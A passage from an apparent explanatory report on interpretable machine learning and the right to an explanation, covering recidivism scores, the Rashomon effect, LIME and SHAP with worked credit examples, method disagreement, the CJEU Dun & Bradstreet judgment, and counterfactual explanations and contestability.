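| Method | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, counting 5 or more as "arrest" | Questionnaire and criminal records | 66.0% |
| Predicting "no arrest" for everyone | None | 54% |

The half-point lead is well within the variation between runs, and both methods are wrong about one person in three. CORELS also had the advantage of training on data from the county where the researchers tested it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors. Still, on this evidence the long questionnaire adds nothing to accuracy.

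The rules treat Black and white defendants about as unevenly as COMPAS does. Black defendants in the data had 4.4 past crimes on average and white defendants 2.6, and anyone reading the list can see why that difference matters. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the list in court, but they value it because people can see what to criticise.

### Equally accurate models, different answers

In the other three runs, CORELS produced a list with one more rule, which predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. This list therefore predicts arrest for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, while the first list does not. When the researchers removed sex from the inputs, they got a third list of comparable accuracy, which predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Both the first and third lists predict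 arrest for a 19-year-old man with three prior offences, but the first does so because of his age and sex, and the third because of his age and record. An objection like Loomis's would therefore have a basis against the first list but not the third.

This is the Rashomon effect, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. When models in the set give different predictions for the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

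*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines how often that happens in practice with RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built simple point-scoring models from records of past releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who did not) of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for boosted trees and 55.3% for RisCanvi.

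They then collected 78 such models with nearly equal accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. On average, two of these models agreed about 91% of people. Agreement could have been much lower. If each model misjudged a third of all people, with the errors spread evenly, 26 models would be wrong about any given person and 52 would be right, so 1,352 of the 3,003 possible pairs would disagree and average agreement would be only 55%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though their weights differed considerably. For the rest, who were mostly close to the cut-off, the prediction depended on which model the prison chose.

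Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Compared with a single point-scoring model, this policy cuts the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as risks from 43% to 28%. It also raises the share of reoffenders it misses from 17% to 31%, which puts the public at greater risk. Publishing one model's weights would not show a prisoner that equally good models disagree about him.

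### What disclosure would fix, and what needs a simpler model

According to Rudin, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if Northpointe published it. With the formula and their completed forms, Loomis could have checked whether his sex affected his score, and Rodríguez could have recalculated his own score without help from other prisoners. ProPublica would not have had to guess how the formula used age.

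With a shorter model, staff would have fewer answers to get wrong, defendants would not have to describe their parents' arrests, and a judge could work out the prediction in her head. Neither change would have removed the racial gap in errors or forced the prison to correct Rodríguez's form.

The main argument against disclosure is commercial. Rudin and colleagues accept that a company can reasonably expect protection for years of research, but they think academics would build such models for free. As a compromise, Wexler suggests that courts let the defence examine a secret method under an order not to reveal it. The makers of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, already allow this and claimed 54% of the US market in 2017. Rudin and colleagues say that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to patent its model, which would make the model public.

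Others worry that people will game a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement. For example, people should have to become better borrowers to raise their credit scores. Her argument is convincing for age and past convictions, which defendants can't change by knowing the rules. It is weaker for a questionnaire, because defendants have a reason to lie if they know that an answer about drugs or money adds points.

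The hardest objection is that some tasks have no known simple model. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that some fields might need black boxes, although she had not come across a high-stakes example. Her proposed rule would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would put pressure on the makers of reoffending scores, but much less on a company whose model reads X-rays or writes text, where there may be no equally accurate interpretable model.

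## Loan decisions explained by scoring each factor

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, held a public contest for explaining models that predict whether people will repay a loan. Google and academics from five universities helped organise it. The organisers asked for models "with both high accuracy and explainability", according to the call for entries quoted on OpenML, an online library of datasets.

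FICO supplied anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record held 23 features from credit-bureau files, such as the average age of a person's accounts and the share of accounts with no late payments. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. About half of the applicants did. FICO also required some features to move the predicted risk in only one direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never raise it.

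According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a complicated black box and then explain it. A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin ignored this and sent in a model that people could read.

### The readable entry

In its contest paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team notes that each of the 23 features already means something to a person. Rudin expects simple models to match black boxes on this kind of data if the features are well prepared.

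*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Duke model in full. The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments and the age of accounts. Within each group, the applicant gets points for each feature. The model converts these points into a risk of default based on that group alone, using the same formula that converted the earlier lender's score into a probability. It then combines the ten risks into one with a second weighted sum. An online tool shows every step and lists the main reasons for a prediction.

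Even a readable model can list redundant reasons. For one demonstration applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, two of the four listed reasons are that the average age of her accounts is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. The second reason adds no information because the first implies it.

Chen and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with that of common alternatives. They trained each alternative twice, once on the original numbers and once on features divided into ranges, as in the Duke model.

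| Model | Original numbers | Features cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network with two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Duke model | not tested | 73.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing the features into ranges, which helped every model. The Duke model's lead over XGBoost is smaller than the variation between test runs, so the comparison supports the claim that readability did not reduce performance here, but not the claim that it improved performance. Other researchers have since reached 74.75% on this data with a neural network.

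FICO gave awards to teams from IBM, Duke and New York University. The top score depended on how useful an entry's explanations were to data scientists who could not see the prediction, and on how long the explanations took to read. An applicant may need a different kind of explanation. AI Explainability 360, an IBM toolkit, has a tutorial on the same data with separate explanations for the data scientist, the loan officer and the customer.

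Lenders that keep using a black-box model need a way to explain individual decisions after the fact, and these explanations can be confusing. Chen and colleagues describe two notices a credit agency might send to the same person, in which the agency praises her for using less than 30% of her available credit and warns that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. She cannot tell whether to open another account, because neither notice shows how the two facts combine in her score.

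### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a method for explaining one prediction of any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, assume that the person explaining the model can feed it inputs and see its outputs, but cannot look inside. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to these predictions. This simple model is a surrogate that only has to be right near one case. LIME chooses the g that minimises

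Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, g is the simple model and z is an altered copy. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits the number of features in g.

A second invented lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, using only two yes/no facts, and approves anyone with at least 60.

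| | No clean payment record | Clean payment record |
|---|---|---|
| **No steady income** | 20 | 50 |
| **Steady income** | 30 | 80 |

A clean record adds 50 points for an applicant with an income and 30 for one without. The applicant in this example has an income but no clean record, so she scores 30 and the lender refuses her the loan.

With two facts there are only four possible copies, including the original. Suppose LIME gives the original a weight of 1, copies with one changed fact 1/4, and the copy with two changed facts 1/16. The best-fitting sum is then

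score ≈ 16.8 + (14 × income) + (46 × clean record)

where each fact counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this account, a clean record is worth 46 points and an income 14. If all four copies had equal weight, the figures would be 40 and 20. If the weights faded very quickly, they would approach 50 and 10, which are the exact effects of changing one fact about this applicant. The person who runs LIME chooses σ, and no value of it is the correct one for every purpose.

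The simple model gives the applicant 30.8 points, close to her actual score of 30. It gives someone with a clean record and no income 62.8, which would mean approval, but the lender's model gives that person 50, which means refusal. The explanation is therefore reasonable for her but wrong for someone who differs from her in both record and income.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to judge a product review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for small models, but the same check is impossible on a black box because nobody knows which features it uses.

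LIME also picks its copies at random when there are too many to try, so two runs can give different explanations. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP, its main alternative, 4. The researchers judged the literature themselves and revised a first draft of the scores from ChatGPT, so the scores are only a rough guide.

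### SHAP shares out the score

The central formula in SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation starts from the average score of some comparison group. It then fixes the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on which facts are already in place, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature i, the result is

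φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, where |S| is the number of features in S and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

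Suppose all four combinations in the lender's table are equally common, so the average score is 45. If SHAP fixes the applicant's income first, the expected score rises to 55, the average of 30 and 80. Fixing her lack of a clean record then lowers it to 30. If SHAP fixes the record first, the expected score falls to 25, the average of 20 and 30, and her income then raises it to 30.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of payment record |
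|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | −25 |
| Record first | +5 | −20 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+7.5** | **−22.5** |

The SHAP values add up to the difference between her score and the average: 45 + 7.5 − 22.5 = 30. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the explanation's inputs gets zero, and that a feature's SHAP value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more in every situation. They prove that only one way of dividing the score has all three properties. For a model that is a weighted sum, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, so the first lender gave a SHAP explanation when it compared its applicant with an average one.

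With 23 features, as in FICO's data, there are more than eight million sets to consider. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of them and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. Unlike in LIME, the weights follow from the Shapley formula, so the user doesn't have to choose a σ. The user still has to choose the comparison group, which the proof of uniqueness doesn't determine.

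### Compared with whom?

The lender could compare the applicant with approved applicants instead of all applicants. Everyone in that group has an income and a clean payment record, and scores 80. She has an income too, so her payment record accounts for the whole 50-point gap between her score and theirs. The lender could also compare her with people who have neither an income nor a clean record.

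| Comparison group | Average score | Income | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +7.5 | −22.5 |
| Approved applicants | 80 | 0 | −50 |
| Applicants with neither | 20 | +10 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and method, and all the arithmetic is correct. Yet in the last row the missing record gets a score of zero, even though it is the only thing keeping her from getting a loan.

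The first row shows why she scored 30 when the average applicant scores 45, and the second shows why she scored 30 when successful applicants score 80. Someone who has just been refused probably wants the second explanation, while an engineer studying how the model treats all its customers may prefer the first. A list of SHAP values is incomplete without the comparison group, so a lender that sends one to an applicant should name the group.

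Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) showed the same effect in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They constructed data with two groups of people and explained one person's result twice. When they switched the comparison from the person's own group to everybody, almost all the credit moved from one feature to the other.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

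The researchers then measured how often this happens. They trained a neural network to predict the COMPAS risk level of 4,937 defendants from seven facts about each. They explained its predictions with six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. They compared how the methods ranked the seven facts, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The measure was negative for multiple defendants in ten of the 15 pairs of methods.

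The conflicts were worse on German credit data with 20 features, and at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. In one exception, the measure reached 0.90 when LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of photographs.

Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the refused applicant, LIME's 46 points estimate what a clean record would add, while SHAP's −22.5 is her shortfall against the average. Almost all the data scientists knew that such raw numbers are not comparable. They expected the methods to agree at least on which features matter most and in which direction, but the methods often did not.

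Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers to see how people choose between conflicting ones. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and the least popular method in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky. An explanation that revealed the asthma error in the pneumonia model would have looked wrong to any doctor, so a developer who trusted intuition would have rejected it. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two said they would measure which explanation matched the model more closely.

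Bordt and colleagues found similar conflicts for a single person in census data. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave most to the ninth. Using a single method would not remove the conflicts, because explanations can also differ between models, which is another example of the Rashomon effect. On a set of diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. One cause is that many methods test the model on combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in real people, where two equally accurate models can behave very differently.

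Their most worrying example uses breast cancer data. They trained one classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels, so it had nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A plausible list of contributions is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

### What an explanation rules out

Even if a lender names the comparison group and calculates every SHAP value exactly, the explanation may not allow any firm conclusion about how the model treats other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, version of 30 November 2026) proves that this depends on how complicated the model could be.

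Günther and colleagues define an informative explanation by comparing what a reader knows before and after seeing it. The reader starts with a set F of all the models she considers possible. Her own score rules out the models that would have given her a different score, and the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The remaining models determine which combinations of scores a random sample of other people could receive. The explanation is informative if it has a chance above zero of ruling out some of those combinations. If it never rules any out, she has learned nothing from it about how the model scores anyone else in the sample, or how it would score her if her own details were different.

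The SHAP values in the two-fact example pass this test if the applicant knows that scores run from 0 to 100, that approval starts at 60 and that the four combinations are equally common. She scored 30, with SHAP values of +7.5 and −22.5. Under the SHAP formula, these values imply that a person with both facts scores exactly 60 more than a person with neither. Since nobody can score below 0, a person with both must score at least 60. She can conclude that a clean record would have got her the loan.

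She cannot work out the whole table from her explanation. The values for the other three combinations are 20, 50 and 80, but 10, 70 and 70 would also fit. With those values, a clean record would be enough without an income.

This reasoning works because there are only four kinds of applicant. Suppose instead that the facts are exact quantities, such as income and debt, and that the model is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions such as "Is the income above 30,400?" Everyone who reaches the same endpoint, or leaf, gets the same score. If the tree can be arbitrarily deep, with no limit on the number of questions in a row, SHAP is completely uninformative.

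The proof relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of real or imaginary people who share at least one exact value with her. When quantities such as income and debt are continuous, a random sample of other people will contain nobody who matches her exactly on either.

The tree that produced the applicant's explanation can be changed to give any number of other people any scores, without changing her score or her SHAP values. Extra questions can put each of these people in a tiny leaf with the chosen score, too small to include anyone who shares a value with the applicant. A correction elsewhere keeps the average score the same. Her explanation fits both the original tree and the new one, so she cannot tell from it which one the lender uses.

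Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the same construction works for any finite number of them, even thousands. It also works for additive models like the one for pneumonia if their curves can jump without limit. SHAP would then give the contribution of age for a patient of exactly 82, but this would guarantee nothing about a patient a few months older. A doctor who has the pneumonia model itself can look at the whole age curve.

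Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with at most three successive splits has at most eight leaves. Once people with different scores in the sample occupy all the leaves, none are left for changing the explanation without changing the predictions. The SHAP values then rule out some of the ways the model could treat the sample. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, which become informative if the model's slope cannot change too abruptly, and for some counterfactual explanations.

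The theorem sets a demanding standard by counting only what a reader can conclude with certainty. Few lenders would build a tree with thousands of tiny leaves around particular customers, and a reader who considers such models unlikely may still learn something from an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to later work.

In another respect the standard is very low, since ruling out a single pattern of predictions can be enough. Programs like XGBoost usually limit the depth of each tree, but a single tree equivalent to all of them combined might have to check hundreds of conditions in a row. SHAP is formally informative for trees with a depth limit that high, but it might rule out almost nothing that matters to an applicant.

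Sovrano and colleagues rate exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for leaving out only features that don't. Given the result above, SHAP could deserve those ratings for one applicant's score and still reveal nothing about the next applicant's. To make the explanation informative, Günther and colleagues recommend adding facts about the model, such as a limit on the model's complexity or a measure of how stable its predictions are. The lender has to disclose those facts, because the applicant cannot get them from the SHAP values.

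### Finding faults in a model

A misleading explanation does less harm to a developer, who can treat it as a lead and test it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

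The researchers tested the model on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, and its accuracy fell to 57.3%. They then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version. It scored lower than the first on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. A developer who compared the two only on the newsgroup messages would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

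People without training in machine learning could make the same repair. Ribeiro and colleagues hired online workers, showed them explanations of the faulty model and asked which words it should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, which took about 11 minutes of work per final model, the retrained models did much better on the web pages. The workers had never seen those pages, so the improvement is good evidence that LIME's explanations had helped them find real faults.

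In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

Günther and colleagues agree that explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead is not a serious problem. Bordt and colleagues accept explanations whenever the person producing them and the person reading them both want to find the fault. But they reject using explanations in disputes over loan refusals, because a bank can choose or manipulate its explanations to make a decision harder to challenge.

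## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as a poor risk. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how D&B had reached that result. Her case went as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. Its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sets out what people in her position can demand.

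CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade-secret protection meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had sent her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found this information insufficient. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough, so CK sued the city.

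The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose to CK. The expert said it had to disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value each factor received in her case, and the intervals within which different data count the same. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court particularly wanted a check because the information D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had found her unfit to pay €10 a month.

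### Which company has to explain

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on contractual necessity or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

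The CJEU ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the condition: another company must "draw strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. In that case, a credit agency can't avoid explaining the score by arguing that it only supplies a number and the phone company makes the decision. Otherwise, nobody who understood the calculation might have to explain it, because the phone company may know the number but not how the agency calculated it.

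### What the Court required, and who can check it

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a genuine right to an explanation. D&B must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The judges derived this from the right to contest a decision, because that right would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision.

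A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even a complex calculation has to be explained. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment omits the quoted words, but the judgment's requirement to explain the procedure means much the same. D&B also has to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

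The phrase "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible explanation of some other calculation would not satisfy it. But CK may be unable to check whether the explanation she receives is faithful, even if she understands it. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let her recalculate her score.

A public body can check it for her, because the GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

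### What followed in Austria

The CJEU interprets the law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. Soon after the judgment, on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies. It warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation must deal with the person's own case. It also said it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine companies that broke the rules.

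In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court rejected another credit agency's trade-secret claim, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. Despite repeated requests, the agency had not specified which information was secret or submitted it for review. The agency had four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

A few months later, the authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had automatically refused a customer because of KSV1870's rating. The campaign group noyb (2025), which represented the customer, reports that nobody had told him about the credit check. The authority ordered an explanation and barred KSV1870 from running automated credit checks on him without his consent. The decision was not final, and noyb expected both companies to appeal.

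Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The agency argued that he had to point to a specific decision, not just the possibility that its score had contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time". On 11 June 2026 the court agreed and overturned a ruling in the man's favour, because the lower court had never established that anyone had made an automated decision about him, or how such a decision had affected him.

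CK's refusal would pass this test, provided the score was decisive. Other people may have more trouble showing that a score was decisive. For example, an online shopper who is not offered payment by invoice may not know there was a score, and the evidence that it mattered is in the shop's records.

### Rights in credit law, the AI Act and the United States

Two newer EU laws contain their own rights to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) discusses both. American law takes a different approach from either.

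| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation, usually with human review and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to state her view, and a review |
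| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk AI system, if the person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A creditor refuses credit | The principal reasons |

EU countries have had to apply the Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. It covers more than the GDPR in one respect, because it applies whenever a check involves automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. But it would not have helped CK, because paying monthly for a continuing service does not count as credit.

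Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already does. Article 86 might still matter for a phone or energy contract if an employee uses a score to make the final decision, since that decision could fall outside both the directive and the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules that the article refers to.

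In the United States, Regulation B requires a creditor to notify the applicant of its decision without being asked, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and it may not simply write that her score was too low. But it need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. If the refusal rests on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the creditor to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can dispute errors.

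An American applicant is therefore more likely to learn that a credit agency was involved, while a European applicant can demand a fuller account of how the agency reached its result.

### The smallest change that would have reversed the decision

The CJEU suggested one form that an explanation for CK could take. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her personal data "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation, a method that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 partly with the GDPR in mind. Their procedure searches for an altered version of the applicant that minimises

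λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the score needed for approval. The first term penalises altered applicants who miss that score, and the second penalises those who differ a lot from the real person. The search raises λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to y′. The distance d divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, so that changes in different features can be compared.

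The applicant to the first invented lender scored −1 and needed 0. Any one of three changes would have been enough: an income of 55 thousand instead of 30 thousand, a debt share of about 17% instead of 50%, or a credit history of four years and four months instead of one year. If income typically varies by 10 thousand, debt share by 10 percentage points and credit history by four years, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 2.5, 3.3 and 0.8. The method reports the change in credit history because its distance is the smallest, although she would have to wait more than three years for it and might be able to pay off her debts sooner. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) notes that it is contentious whether anyone can define a sensible measure of similarity.

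Counterfactuals do avoid one problem with feature attribution, which can point an applicant to a change that won't get her approved. In the second lender's table, approval required 60 points, and an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record scored 20. Compared with the average of 45, her SHAP values are −7.5 for income and −17.5 for the record. A letter based on these values would give the record as the main reason. If she cleared it and applied again, she would score 50 and be refused again. A steady income alone would give her 30. The only counterfactual that leads to approval changes both facts, which raises her score to 80.

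A counterfactual might not have helped CK get a contract. The expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. A customer cannot change her age, but if she learns that it led to the refusal, she may have an argument to make in court.

### Changing the outcome or showing that it was wrong

Researchers call the first of these uses recourse and the second contestability. Applicants who seek recourse accept the refusal and want to know what to change so that the lender approves them next time and they repay the loan. Applicants who contest a refusal believe the lender misjudged them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods serve recourse much better than contestability.

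They distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid, which nobody can observe at the time. It is epistemically incorrect if the lender should have approved her on the available facts and by its own standard. In symbols, the lender should approve her when

P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ

where Y = 1 means that she repays, x stands for her true details and τ is the cut-off the lender has chosen. The lender can get this wrong because its model estimates the probability badly or because its records about her contain mistakes.

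Suppose a lender tells an applicant that €100 more in yearly income would have got her the loan. She may feel that she deserves the same answer as someone who earns €100 more but is otherwise like her. Even if she is right, the wrong decision could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, although larger loans are normally harder to repay. If LIME's simple model fits closely enough, some of the lender's probabilities for similar applicants are wrong. The decisions could all still be correct, since a lender with a 50% cut-off refuses her whether it estimates her chance of repaying at 20% or 30%.

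Freiesleben and colleagues prove that conflicts like these mean the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but they also give counterexamples in which the decision about her is correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so this gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal. They accept, however, that a nearby error could be a starting point for a challenge.

Their proofs concern accuracy, and they deliberately leave discrimination to other researchers. An explanation can be much more useful for questions of discrimination. A counterfactual showing that a woman with his record would have scored lower would have given Loomis direct evidence for his complaint about the use of sex in scoring, whether or not the score predicted his behaviour correctly.

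### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards. One is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models that appeared in the research on reoffending scores. Suppose a lender's training process could have produced ten equally good models, of which seven refuse an applicant and three approve her. Seven are wrong if she deserves approval and three are wrong if she deserves refusal, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

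This is a good reason for a person to look at the application again. It seems too weak to justify an automatic reversal, since most of the models still support the refusal. It also does not help an applicant whom all ten models misjudge in the same way.

An applicant has a stronger case when the lender's data about her are wrong. If she can prove the error and show that the model would approve her with the correct facts, then the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard. Glenn Rodríguez had to use other prisoners' forms to work out the effect of one wrong answer. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people "what-if" access, which would let them enter corrected facts and see the new result.

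The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student whom software flags for cheating could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant could show a signed contract for a better job. In support, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions based on more evidence lead on average to no more wrong decisions. If all errors count equally, this holds with a cut-off of 50%. With a stricter cut-off, new evidence can push many good borrowers just below it, causing more errors even if it saves the lender money. The applicant also has to persuade someone that her evidence matters, because the lender may have no model that can use it.

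Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about single counterfactuals, which they consider an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people choose and test a limited number themselves. The applicant who scored 20 could try a steady income, then a clean record, then both, and these three queries would reveal the lender's whole table. With FICO's 23 features, a few queries would reveal only a small part of the model, so they would mainly help people who already suspect a particular mistake.

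These proposals would cost companies money. They would have to train several models, read the evidence people send in and perhaps expose part of their method through the queries. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest means little without such access, and that if a company can't provide it, the decision may not be suitable for automation. They argue that the GDPR already supports their proposals, since it lets people state their view and requires companies to correct inaccurate data. The CJEU has not gone that far, and its suggestion about changed data would let D&B choose which changes to report.

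### Explanations that discourage appeals

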